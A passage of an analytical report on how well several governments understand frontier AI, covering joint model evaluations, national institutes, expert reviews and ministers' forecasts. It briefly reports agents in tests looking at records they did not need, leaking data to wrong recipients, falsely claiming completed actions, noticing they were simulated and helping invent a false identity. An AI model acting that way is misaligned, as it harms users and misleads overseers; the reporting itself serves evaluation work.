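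Canada's testers also tried a small filtering model on the Farsi prompts. It flagged every fraud task as harmful and 96.5% of the tasks on sensitive information. Many of the sensitive-information tasks were harmless requests, so the filter may have been flagging almost everything.

The samples were too small for fine comparisons. Each model attempted each task once per language, and a score of 46% on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The English baseline is also uncertain. The Canadian appendix gives Model A a pass rate of 57% and the French appendix gives 60%, perhaps because the two teams treated unclear cases differently.

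Translation added more errors. Sometimes a name was translated in the task but not in the tool the agent needed, so the tool failed. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation. One helped invent a false identity while advising the user to run such simulations responsibly.

The cyber tests had faulty puzzles and computers. One puzzle had instructions to open "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which ruined four of ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. A stronger model could have worked around many of these faults, but the published scores probably understate what both models could do.

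The institutes found most of the problems on this list themselves, by reading transcripts and comparing notes, and then published them, so it would be unfair to conclude that they were bad at testing. The exercise is good evidence that several governments had people who could run a test and notice when it had gone wrong, but much weaker evidence that they understood the frontier. Four of the main models were open-weight, small enough to be well behind the frontier, or both, and Seah and colleagues put method ahead of results.

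### Agreement on methods, and a later test

When the Network's members met again in San Diego in December 2025, they dropped "safety" from its name and made Britain its coordinator, as the British government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

In February 2026 they published their points of agreement on automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points. Evaluators should set a clear objective, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, choose settings that suit the objective, and check the results for faults. They should report each evaluation separately, state how uncertain the results are, write the main findings for non-specialists, and consider different languages and cultures.

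Careful experimenters would accept these points, but the members had not settled how much to publish, what to test first on a limited budget, how strict a reporting template should be, or how to test a whole AI system rather than a model. They also had not agreed whether every test should start from a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm. The American institute called the consensus "preliminary", and NIST (2026) said it would keep promoting American interests in the discussions.

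The first full guidance followed in July, when the members met in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives practical advice, such as how to spot tests that have become too easy and how to check automatic graders against human judgement. It leaves out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps someone do a dangerous task. Most of AISI's important findings came from these kinds of tests. The Network plans to cover agents next.

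The guidance is also mainly for independent evaluators who help businesses and governments adopt AI. It will help them, but a ministry wanting to know whether a new model could attack its power grid would need a different document.

Singapore and South Korea had meanwhile gone further in testing agents. In June 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reported a test of whether three agents would leak private information while doing 12 ordinary jobs, such as welcoming a new employee or handling a refund. Nobody attacked the agents or asked them for anything harmful.

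None of the three agents completed all the tasks both correctly and safely. They often finished a task but looked at records they did not need or sent information to the wrong person. Some claimed to have done things they had not. A company that checked only whether tasks were completed would miss many of these failures.

The design fixed some of the problems from 2025. The two institutes scored correctness and safety separately, with 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions for each task. If an agent never sent an email, the graders gave it no credit for keeping secrets out of that email. They also recorded how often this happened, so that an agent that failed to do its tasks would not be mistaken for a safe one.

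Each institute built its own version of the test environment, which let them check whether a finding depended on one team's software. This shows more skill than translating or annotating someone else's tasks. But the test covered office work, so a minister would learn little from it about how far the best models have advanced in cyber attack or biology.

### What an institute can learn without early access

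A small institute can start by testing open-weight models, and can remove their safeguards through further training. South Korea's comparison of six models in 2025 is a modest example. However, open-weight models trail closed ones by several months.

An institute can also buy access to released models at low cost. In July, AISI put the cost of a full run on a cyber range with a leading Claude model at about $85. At that rate, a hundred runs would cost around $8,500, well under 1% of the Australian institute's yearly budget. Newer models may cost more, but the main obstacle is finding people who can build the range and interpret what happens on it.

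A purchased model comes with its safeguards on, though, and an American order can cut it off, as happened with Fable 5 in June.

Another difficulty is how quickly new models are released. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after Fable 5. An institute that took two months to test Fable 5 and write up the results would have had about four weeks before its report no longer covered the latest model. One of the Network's French members has suggested starting with a light test and going deeper only if the first results could change a decision, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That is sensible advice for an institute with a few million dollars a year.

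A small institute can add the most by testing models in its national languages. American developers have less reason to examine how a model behaves in Telugu or Khmer, and AISI has few people who could check. In 2026, Singapore brought together participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries to look for data leaks in AI applications. In its summary, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) describes inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages. IMDA warns in its early notes on the event that attackers might get past safeguards more easily in some regional languages.

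Singapore also ran the Hindi tests in the 2025 exercise. It found that the two agents behaved safely in about 37% of cases in Hindi, only three percentage points lower than in English. India has several hundred million Hindi speakers, and its government could use that result immediately, but a foreign institute decided what to test and how to score it.

However good the institute is, it can't see unreleased models, accidents inside companies or plans for the next round of training. It may also get AISI's findings months late.

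Early access to a model matters much more for cyber security and biological threats, where the whole benefit can be a few months of warning, than for many other decisions. An education minister, for example, mostly needs to know how the released version behaves with schoolchildren, and a good institute can find that out within weeks of release.

### Comparing the six

The table covers the same four questions for each country. Where the answer is "unclear", the institute may still be doing the work in private, or reporting it only in its own language.

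| Country | Own tests | Early access | Regular reports to ministers | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes, on agents and languages | Not confirmed | Unclear, but a policy agency helps run the institute | Detailed, several with partners |
| Japan | Took part in joint tests; more is unclear | Limited use of Mythos Preview, two months after its announcement | Unclear | Guides and joint reports |
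| South Korea | Yes, on agents | Not confirmed | Unclear | Detailed joint reports |
| Canada | Yes, as part of joint tests | Limited use of Mythos Preview, through its cyber agency | Unclear | Joint reports and advice on methods |
| Australia | Yes, as part of joint tests | Not confirmed; agreement with Anthropic | Planned | Joint reports |
| India | Unclear | Not confirmed | Unclear | Unclear |

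The third column is the weakest. Australia's briefs describe informing the rest of government as a main purpose of its institute, but the two submissions are about recruitment, budgets and computers. The submissions show that ministers heard regularly about the creation of the institute, but not whether anyone now tells them what the latest models can do.

The pattern fits the World Internet Conference's finding that most of the countries it assessed were better prepared in institutions than in technical evaluation. At least five of these six governments have taken part in a serious test, which many others have not, but most of the detailed results came from work that Singapore or Britain led.

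Singapore has the strongest case for ranking first among the six. It designed and ran the larger part of the 2025 exercise, built the software for it, and has since tested models with Japan, Canada and South Korea. Other institutes worked closely enough with Singapore to see its mistakes and were still willing to rely on its work. Its lead in testing agents and languages is fairly firm over Japan, Canada, Australia and India, but narrower over South Korea, because the two institutes shared the 2026 test equally.

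Singapore's lead in understanding frontier AI is much less certain. Its published tests cover fraud, leaks and everyday office tasks, and its officials could be excellent at running them without knowing how close a model is to designing a pathogen. Australia has more relevant experience in cyber testing because it worked directly with AISI and the EU AI Office, but the tests used open models that could not solve most of the hard puzzles.

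Japan has the best access of these countries. Its institute has a standing arrangement with Anthropic, and its government had access to Mythos Preview in June. However, that access came through the finance ministry, and the institute may have learned little from it. Canada is in a similar position, since its cyber agency got access to the model.

Language probably skews the comparison too. Singapore publishes everything in English and often writes the final report for the group, so outsiders see its work first. Japanese and Korean officials write many of their papers for readers at home. If either government has good internal briefings on frontier models, it could be better informed than Singapore's without many foreigners knowing.

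## Research institutes and experts outside government

A government with few testers can ask experts who live in its country. Canada and Germany have many such experts, so they are useful cases for judging how much this helps. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio works in Montreal, but in April 2026 no Canadian department was on Anthropic's access list for Claude Mythos Preview. Germans hold two of the 40 seats on the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, but until June 2026 nobody in Germany was in charge of combining what its ministries knew.

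Neither case proves that the experts made no difference. Access to Mythos Preview depended mostly on Anthropic and the White House, and German officials may have consulted professors regularly without outsiders knowing. But having experts nearby is not enough. Officials have to ask them questions, and the experts have to know things that officials can't easily find out for themselves.

### What the institutes produce

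The table lists the main institutes outside the United States and China. The last column gives each institute's role in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the yearly evidence review that Bengio, Clare and colleagues published in February.

| Institute | Country | Main work | Part in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Britain | Policy research | A writer; commented on a draft |
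| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Britain | Policy research and proposals | A chapter lead and a writer from the wider university |
| Cambridge centres | Britain | Long-term risks and social effects | A writer from the wider university |
| Apollo Research | Britain | Testing models for deception | A writer |
| Centre for Future Generations | Belgium | Forecasts and EU policy | No listed role |
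| SaferAI | France | Methods for managing AI risk | A chapter lead; commented on a draft |
| Mila | Canada | Academic machine learning | The chair, a writer and part of the secretariat |
| LawZero | Canada | Safer designs for AI | The chair |

Most of these institutes work mainly from published information, so they can rarely tell a minister about an unreleased model. They are more useful for advice on where AI is heading and how it will affect a country.

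The Centre for Future Generations co-wrote the study by Negele and colleagues, who judge that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. They note that the computing power used in training has grown about fivefold a year, and the efficiency of training methods about threefold. They present the forecast as one plausible scenario, and the words "or even earlier" make it hard to prove wrong. The forecast is still useful to officials, because energy and pensions ministries already plan that far ahead.

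Oxford's initiative has estimated the cost of staying at the frontier. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) starts from about $480m for the leading training run of 2025 and multiplies by 2.4 each year to reach $6.6bn in 2028. It also quotes a Cambridge researcher, Haydn Belfield, who expects $1bn to $10bn by then. The two forecasts agree, but Belfield's range is so wide that this means little. Anthropic's chief executive expected runs of $5bn to $10bn as early as 2026, against $1.15bn in the Oxford forecast. An official who read all three forecasts would learn roughly how high costs will rise, but not when.

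GovAI's work on open models shows how slowly research can spread. In 2023 it published a study of the risks and benefits of releasing highly capable models openly. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cited that study in its warning that such models are difficult to control. Two of the study's authors now work at other British think tanks and helped to write Bengio's review.

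Apollo Research is the most technical of the British institutes. It tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them, which matters to any government that relies on test results. SaferAI's Malcolm Murray led a chapter of the review. Bengio founded the academic institute Mila and later, in 2025, the much smaller non-profit LawZero. Their most visible contribution to governments so far has been Bengio's time.

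### The count of top researchers

Abecassis and colleagues also report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure may make the rest of the world look stronger than it is.

To get it, they took the 100 most-cited people on Google Scholar who carried the label "machine learning" on 25 October 2025, and looked up their public biographies. A researcher counted if at least one of two things was true:

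- they currently worked at an institution outside the United States and China;
- they came originally from some other country.

The 87 exclude only the 13 people who both come from and work in the United States or China, so a researcher who was born in India and has spent thirty years at a company in California counts. Abecassis and colleagues don't say how many of the 87 work outside the two countries. The figure would be the same if 20 of them did and the other 67 had emigrated to America.

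Researchers choose their own labels on Google Scholar, so the ranking leaves out someone who lists only "computer vision". It also favours people whose best-known papers are ten or twenty years old, because citations accumulate over a career. Many of the engineers who train today's frontier models publish very little, so the ranking can miss them too.

The figure makes more sense for its original purpose. The memo proposes that middle-sized countries build a frontier model together and suggests they could "call home" leading researchers, so it is reasonable to count emigrants as possible recruits. But emigrants add little to their home government's knowledge while they stay abroad. Officials would have to contact them, and an engineer at OpenAI presumably can't discuss an unreleased model with a foreign ministry.

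The figure also cannot show which governments are better off, because it combines every country except two. The United Nations panel reports that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid technological change. This is compatible with the Oxford count, because the researchers it includes mostly work for universities and companies.

### How knowledge reaches officials

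The most direct way for governments to gain outside expertise is to hire the experts, and Britain has done this most. Jade Leung of AISI, for example, had worked at GovAI and OpenAI before she joined the government. But an expert who becomes an official can brief ministers in private and can no longer criticise them in public, so a country that hires all its best experts loses some of its outside checks.

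In Britain the influence probably runs both ways. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe GovAI and Apollo Research as part of an ecosystem that emerged around AISI and the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. GovAI is several years older than AISI, so Britain had some of these experts before it had an institute to hire them. But AISI must also have made Britain a more attractive place to do such work. Simply comparing countries with and without strong institutes can't separate the two effects.

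Advisory posts are common and easy to document. Governments nominated the outside advisers to Bengio's review, and Australia's was Liming Zhu, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). Zhu is a research director at CSIRO, a technical partner of Australia's AI Safety Institute, so anything he learned from the drafts could easily reach the institute. Former government advisers also write for research institutes. K. VijayRaghavan, once the Indian government's principal scientific adviser, co-wrote the Oxford memo with 28 others.

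Bengio's review is the best example of a commissioned report. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks recommends solutions* notes that the British government commissioned it and that AISI housed its secretariat. Mila provided the rest. A commissioned report has at least one reader who asked for it, unlike the study by Negele and colleagues.

There is less public record of secondments, in which an expert works in a ministry for a fixed period and then returns to their old job. The UN panel suggests technical secondments for regulators as one way to build capacity, but names no government that has arranged them.

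It is much harder to show that any of these channels changed what a minister believed. Kanishka Narayan of Britain and Ashwini Vaishnaw of India both signed forewords for Bengio's review. This is good evidence that their offices knew about the review, but not that either minister read it.

### Two reports for every government

The two large reports of 2026 are free to read. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called the panel's findings "available to every government" in the press release from the United Nations (2026). The reports therefore can't explain why one government is better informed than another, except through how carefully officials read them. They do raise the minimum level of understanding, because an official in a small country with no institute can now get a competent summary of the field in an afternoon.

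More than 30 people, led by Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report*. Advisers nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN commented on a full draft. They gave only technical feedback, and the writers decided the final text. The nominating countries include China but not the United States. They also include Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, so each of these three has at least one nominee who was asked to review a detailed account of frontier AI. This is weak evidence of how well their governments understand the subject, which is otherwise very hard to judge, but it is better evidence than their positions in the general AI indices.

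The UN chose its panel more politically. Guterres proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The General Assembly appointed them in February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations. The members serve in a personal capacity, and two of them are American. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

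A seat on the panel does not measure a country's knowledge of frontier AI. The only British member, Sonia Livingstone, is best known for research on children and the internet. Her expertise suits a panel whose subjects include schools, farming, human rights and minority languages, but it is unrelated to AISI's lead in testing.

The review by Bengio and colleagues is narrower and covers risks at the frontier in more depth. Both reports describe fast progress, and the later one describes it as faster.

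| Measure | Bengio's review, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the length of software tasks AI can complete to double | About 7 months | 4.6 months since October 2024 |
| Best score on graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | Over 80% | Around 95% |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Even chance of 75% by 2030 | 88% already reached |

The first row matters most for planning. Task length grows about 11-fold in two years if it doubles every seven months, and about 37-fold if it doubles every 4.6 months. An official who had planned around the slower rate in February would have needed a new plan by July.

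Bengio and his co-writers present four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stalled progress to AI that matches people at most cognitive work. They find little agreement among experts on which is most likely. This is an honest account, but it gives little help to a minister deciding how much to spend on retraining workers.

Readers also need to check the numbers. The chapter on AI in 2030 opens with a forecast that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by then. About a page later, the figure is roughly 3,000-fold. Fivefold growth a year would produce the first figure after three years and the second after about five. There may be a good reason for the difference, but two officials could disagree only because they quoted different pages.

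### How quickly the reports date

The FrontierMath forecast went out of date fastest. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, experts gave an even chance that AI would score 75% by 2030. Five months after their review appeared, the UN panel reported a score of 88%. The two figures may not cover exactly the same problems, but the experts still underestimated the pace of progress by years.

The review's list of what AI could not do became just as outdated. In February most experts agreed that AI could not independently carry out projects lasting several days, or solve mathematics problems that need new insight. In April Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network, a task that would take a human expert more than two working days. AI also passed the limit on mathematics before the end of the year. The review is one of the most careful documents in the field, but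 an official who relied on its list in December would have been badly misinformed.

Some of the delay comes from careful checking. The review's charts of benchmark scores end in November 2025, and the drafts then had to go through specialists, government nominees, senior advisers, companies and charities. The UN panel was quicker. It first met in March 2026, held more than 60 online meetings and published its report on 1 July, with benchmark scores from that spring. But it had not yet consulted widely outside its members, which is partly why the report is called preliminary.

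Both groups know about the problem. Bengio and colleagues call their review a static snapshot and issue shorter updates between editions. The first update came out in October 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025). The UN panel plans briefs on single subjects. It also plans another annual report in time for a meeting in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. If task lengths keep doubling every 4.6 months, they will grow about 4.5-fold between the two annual reports.

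Agreement between these four reports is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they share contributors and so are not independent. Bengio chaired one, co-chaired another and co-wrote the Oxford memo. Maximilian Negele worked on the Oxford memo and the European study, and Lucia Velasco worked on those two and Bengio's review. Their shared conclusions may well be right, and few people know the subject.

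The reports share data as well as people. Both rely on two American non-profits, taking many of their benchmark scores from Epoch AI and their figures on task length from METR. If METR's method has a flaw, officials in different countries will read the same wrong figures in both reports.

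## What officials say and how their forecasts fare

Since July 2026 any government has been able to read two competent, free reviews of frontier AI. What ministers say in public gives some idea of what they took from these reviews, or from better sources. Most speeches about AI are little use for this, because a speechwriter can call the technology powerful and fast-moving without knowing anything about it. Four questions help to find the more informative ones:

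1. Does the speaker name a capability and a date, so that others can check the claim later?
2. Does the speaker give a reason, such as a test result or a trend?
3. Does a decision or a budget come with the statement?
4. Does the government revise the statement when the evidence changes?

Decisions are the hardest evidence of understanding to fake, because they require giving something up. Officials rarely put dates on their forecasts, probably because a minister who gives a date can turn out to be wrong.

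### Von der Leyen's date

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, did give a date. At the EU's annual budget conference in 2025, she said that when the current budget was negotiated, "we thought AI would only approach human ...". The Commission now expected this "already next year", as Negele and colleagues quote her.

Nobody can score the forecast, because the capability it describes can be read in two ways. On a generous reading, the prediction came true early, when AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The forecast was wrong if it meant that AI would decide for itself what was worth investigating. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, notes that people at AI companies still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

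She also seems to have given no reason for her date; Negele and colleagues cite only the speech. The date was sooner than the two to five years that heads of AI companies were suggesting for AGI. The Commission is more careful in its AI Continent Action Plan. It anticipates that the next generation of frontier models could bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", but gives no year.

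The size of the revision is less remarkable given how far other forecasts moved. In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, put AGI about 50 years away; by late 2024, it put AGI in 2031. Metaculus and the Commission used different definitions, but the Commission's old date of 2050 was, if anything, early for its time. Von der Leyen's remark is decent evidence that someone in her office followed the debate about AI, but much weaker evidence that anyone there had studied a model.

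### Britain's speeches, September to November 2026

Andy Burnham was vaguer when he addressed the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He called AI a source of disruption and a multiplier of risk, and said that "we must heed" the warnings about it, according to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026). He also said that AI "will multiply the threat" from cyberattacks, according to the official transcript, *PM speech at UNGA* (Burnham, 2026). He did not say which new AI abilities worried him or when he expected them.

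The prime minister's stated reason was that people in the industry were worried. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that one of them, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic and said that AI's builders believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Citing their worry was an odd choice, because the prime minister's own institute had just tested an unreleased OpenAI model and he could have cited its results.

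The decisions Burnham announced were mostly promises. He announced an AI defence partnership with the United States but gave no details, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards. He would also introduce new laws if needed, according to *UK PM Andy Burnham Tells UN* (2026).

Earlier British ministers had done better on some of the four questions. In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, told the General Assembly that Britain would hold a summit on frontier AI that November, and it did (UN News, *World must pass ‘AI stress test’, UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit*, 2023). Two years later, Lammy told the Security Council that "superintelligence is on the horizon" (*We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*), which is more alarming than anything Burnham said in New York. Judging understanding by alarm would suggest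 that the British government knew less in 2026 than in 2025, even though AISI had another year of test results by then.

Burnham was much more specific on 30 November, ten weeks after the UN speech. He warned of "Recursive Self Improvement", in which AI systems build their successors without human control, and called it a dangerous tipping point. He still gave no date, but he cited AISI's advice and his own calls with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Prime Minister's Office listed decisions alongside the warning. The Budget had set aside another £500m for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham also wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, whose proposed guardrails include prompt incident reports from developers and checks by independent experts.

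AISI's letter to Burnham gave reasons that outsiders can follow over time. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post, summarises its figures:

- Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.
- OpenAI reported that for each day a researcher worked, AI agents did almost six eight-hour days of work under that researcher's direction, up from half a day at the start of the year.
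- The non-profit METR estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as before.

Two of the three figures come from companies describing themselves, which limits even the best advice a prime minister can get. AISI also told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

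### South Korea and Canada

South Korea's science ministry reported that Epoch AI had added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models, according to *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a paper from Brookings, a Washington think tank. For 2025, the ministry counted 59 notable models from the United States, 35 from China and eight from South Korea.

These numbers are easy to check, and the government backs them with public support for several competing groups of developers. But they concern building AI rather than understanding it. A notable model can be well behind the frontier, as Brookings says the Korean ones are, and the count is not a forecast of what the best models will do next year.

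The day before Burnham spoke, Norway and Finland launched an initiative for international control of AI. More than 20 countries, including Canada, Germany and Ireland, joined by signing a joint statement, according to *Burnham* in the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad. A government can sign such a statement because its experts are alarmed or because friendly governments have signed. Britain did not join, but that is no evidence that it understood AI less well than the signatories.

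| Statement | Capability and date | Reason | Decision or money | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen, 2025 | Near-human reasoning in 2026 | None quoted | Data-centre plans, announced separately | Moved from 2050 |
| Burnham, 22 September 2026 | Neither | Warnings from the industry | G20 plan; US partnership without details | Far more specific by November |
| Burnham, 30 November 2026 | AI that builds its successors; no date | AISI's advice and calls with companies | Cabinet committee; £500m | Too early to say |
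| South Korean ministry, 2026 | Neither | An outside list of models | Support for domestic developers | Count updated |

### The "awareness gap"

In *The Awareness Gap*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that "middle powers" underestimate both the scope and the speed of AI progress. By "middle powers" he means advanced economies without a strong position of their own in AI, roughly the G20 minus the United States and China.

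Leicht's main evidence is how little middle powers reacted to American export controls. The Biden administration drew up a "diffusion framework" that sorted countries into three tiers and limited exports of advanced AI chips to the lower ones. It put India in the second tier and split the EU's members between tiers, which threatened any joint European project. Officials dealt with it at fairly low levels and the public barely noticed, though Leicht had expected outrage, or at least hard bargaining by heads of government. When the Trump administration scrapped the framework and began to design a replacement, most middle powers again took little notice.

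He sees three possible bad outcomes. A country that realises too late how much AI infrastructure it needs might accept Chinese help on ruinous terms. A country with nothing to gain from AI might try to slow it down, for instance by restricting exports of chip-making machines. Or a country might lose jobs to AI without being able to tax the foreign companies that profit, and then be unable to pay for welfare. He adds that the gap hurts the United States too, because governments that don't know how much they need American AI won't offer much for it.

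Leicht exempts the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The UAE saw that it had the money to buy chips and the energy to run them, and it negotiated a deal that the old framework would have ruled out. Britain, Leicht writes, "seems uniquely aware" of what AI progress means.

The argument is plausible, but silence is poor evidence of ignorance, because governments often object to an ally's policy in private. The framework also ended before it did most of them much harm, so those that waited lost little. The argument is generous in exempting the Emirates, since their deal shows an understanding of chips rather than of models.

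Leicht warned in his essay that Washington might one day restrict who could use frontier models, and in June 2026 it did so with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He also doubted that any single piece of news would wake the middle powers up, but within weeks of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview, Japan and the Commission were both pressing for access. The gap has probably narrowed since he wrote, at least for cyber security.

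### Judging governments by what they do

Leicht advises readers to ignore announcements and judge middle powers "by their deeds". The EU's actions have not matched von der Leyen's forecast. In February 2025 the EU announced plans that included €20bn for AI "gigafactories", or very large data centres. Brookings reports that it opened the tender on 30 July 2026, with up to €10bn of public money. Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, that a big data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build. On that estimate, the first gigafactory would open in 2028 at the earliest, well after the year von der Leyen expected AI to approach human reasoning.

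However, Brookings thinks European officials understand their dependence on foreign AI, and blames slow action on competition between member states over who pays and who gets the data centres. If so, better briefings would change little. Ignorance could still play a part, because an official can know that Europe depends on American models without knowing how fast those models are improving.

A fairer test would be whether governments take cheap steps that few people oppose. A Commission that believed its president's date could at least have hired more than 36 people to evaluate models, even under rigid pay rules. Building a frontier model is a worse test, because a finance minister could understand AI perfectly and still refuse to fund it. In the same interview, Leicht guessed that a joint project by middle powers would cost about $500bn over four years, and doubted that any treasury would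 pay its share.

The proposed remedies also require officials to know different things. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. To do that, officials need to know what the newest models do well in ordinary work and keep up as the models change. Ball has advised the White House on AI, and the paper's advice suits American companies, though it may still be right.

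Brookings puts more weight on keeping a choice of suppliers. It wants middle powers to be able to switch between models and cloud providers, and to pool their strengths in robotics and industry. A government following this plan has to know which models can replace each other and how much it would lose by switching. Japan's Noetra project shows the limits of such independence. It aims to build Japanese models for robots and factories, but plans to train them on about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia.

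### How to score a forecast

The simplest way to score a forecast is to compare the predicted number with the real one. For probabilities, forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. If an event happens, someone who gave it an 80% chance scores 0.04, and someone who gave it 20% scores 0.64. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. A single score can be due to luck, so a fair comparison needs dozens of forecasts.

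In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected more progress than most, but he predicted a top score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and models had reached 94% by September.

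Misses like these are not fully independent, since one unexpectedly good year for AI can make many forecasts wrong at once. Benchmark scores and revenue are also weak evidence of how quickly AI will change most people's jobs. But the result should trouble officials who treat company leaders' predictions as sales talk. Leicht reports that visits from the heads of AI laboratories have made many European policymakers more sceptical of big claims, a scepticism that would have misled them over these 18 months.

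Todd's findings also correct Burnham's office, which said AI was advancing "much faster than anyone expected". Company leaders had expected slightly more.

Few governments publish anything that others could score in this way. The best candidates are AISI's estimates of how fast AI's cyber skills were growing, which proved too low. The experts in Todd's review erred in the same direction, so AISI's error doesn't suggest that British officials were worse informed than other people.

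AISI could easily turn Burnham's warning into a proper forecast by publishing, say, a 60% chance that Anthropic will report AI leading more than half of its research by the end of 2027. Its *Technical primer* already discusses what evidence would help governments track such automation.

### When AGI might arrive

In December 2025, Negele and colleagues gave a window for AGI of 2030 to 2040, or sooner, which is too imprecise to score. It also rests partly on old forecasts. A 2023 review they use gives a median in the mid-2040s for forecasts based on judgement and in the 2080s for mathematical models.

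Their reasons are easier to check than their forecast window. They noted that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months, which would bring month-long tasks within reach by 2031. The UN's scientific panel has since measured a doubling time of 4.6 months. At that rate, the same number of doublings would take about two-thirds as long, and AI would be able to complete month-long tasks by around spring 2029.

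Newer forecasts differ even more widely. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) gives some of the earliest dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later ones from a panel polled in April and May. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, took a position between the two in a November debate, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

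| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Negele and colleagues | AI matches people at most useful cognitive work | Plausibly 2030–2040, or sooner |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median of 2047, if this century |
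| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | As above | Median of 2050, if this century |

The forecasts disagree partly because they define their milestones differently. AI could match people at most useful cognitive work years before it beats strong professionals in every such job, so the panel's late dates are compatible with the window Negele and colleagues give. The AI Futures Project sets a harder milestone than Negele and colleagues but expects it sooner, so if the project's forecast is right, their window starts too late.

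Superforecasters did worst in Todd's scores, which is a reason to discount the slow forecasts somewhat. But someone who underestimates benchmark scores may still be right that hospitals and law firms will take decades to automate. A finance ministry should probably treat AGI before 2030 as a serious possibility and plan for it, without staking its whole budget on it.

### Copied alarm and private advice

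Ministers can easily repeat alarmed language they have heard elsewhere. On 12 October, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, said that the world was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence". He might have meant that AI was about to surpass people, or he might have been using the US government's new official name for AI, which Trump had used at the UN three weeks earlier. AISI's first proposals on technical practice for AI developers, published the same day as the speech, are better evidence of the government's understanding than his wording.

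A leader who speaks cautiously may also have been well advised. Burnham had diplomatic reasons to be vague at the UN. Trump had told the same assembly a few hours earlier that the United States rejected any global control of AI, and Anthropic had recently released a model without giving it to AISI first. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, said Britain's special access to American models was partly why it would want to stay aligned with the United States, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. A government without such access risked less by expressing concern.

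Officials may also have been blunter in private. Hits Radio reports that they had told AI companies to give Britain full sight of new models and had threatened legislation. Or Burnham may have known less in September than in November, when he received new figures on automated research.

Even AISI's tone differed between two documents it published on the same day. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), written by its directors, helped persuade the prime minister to speak of a tipping point. In the accompanying *Technical primer*, AISI stressed that the speed of automation was uncertain and that progress could slow down. Outsiders can compare the two only because Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter. Officials in Tokyo, Paris or Seoul may have written something equally well informed that their ministers kept private.
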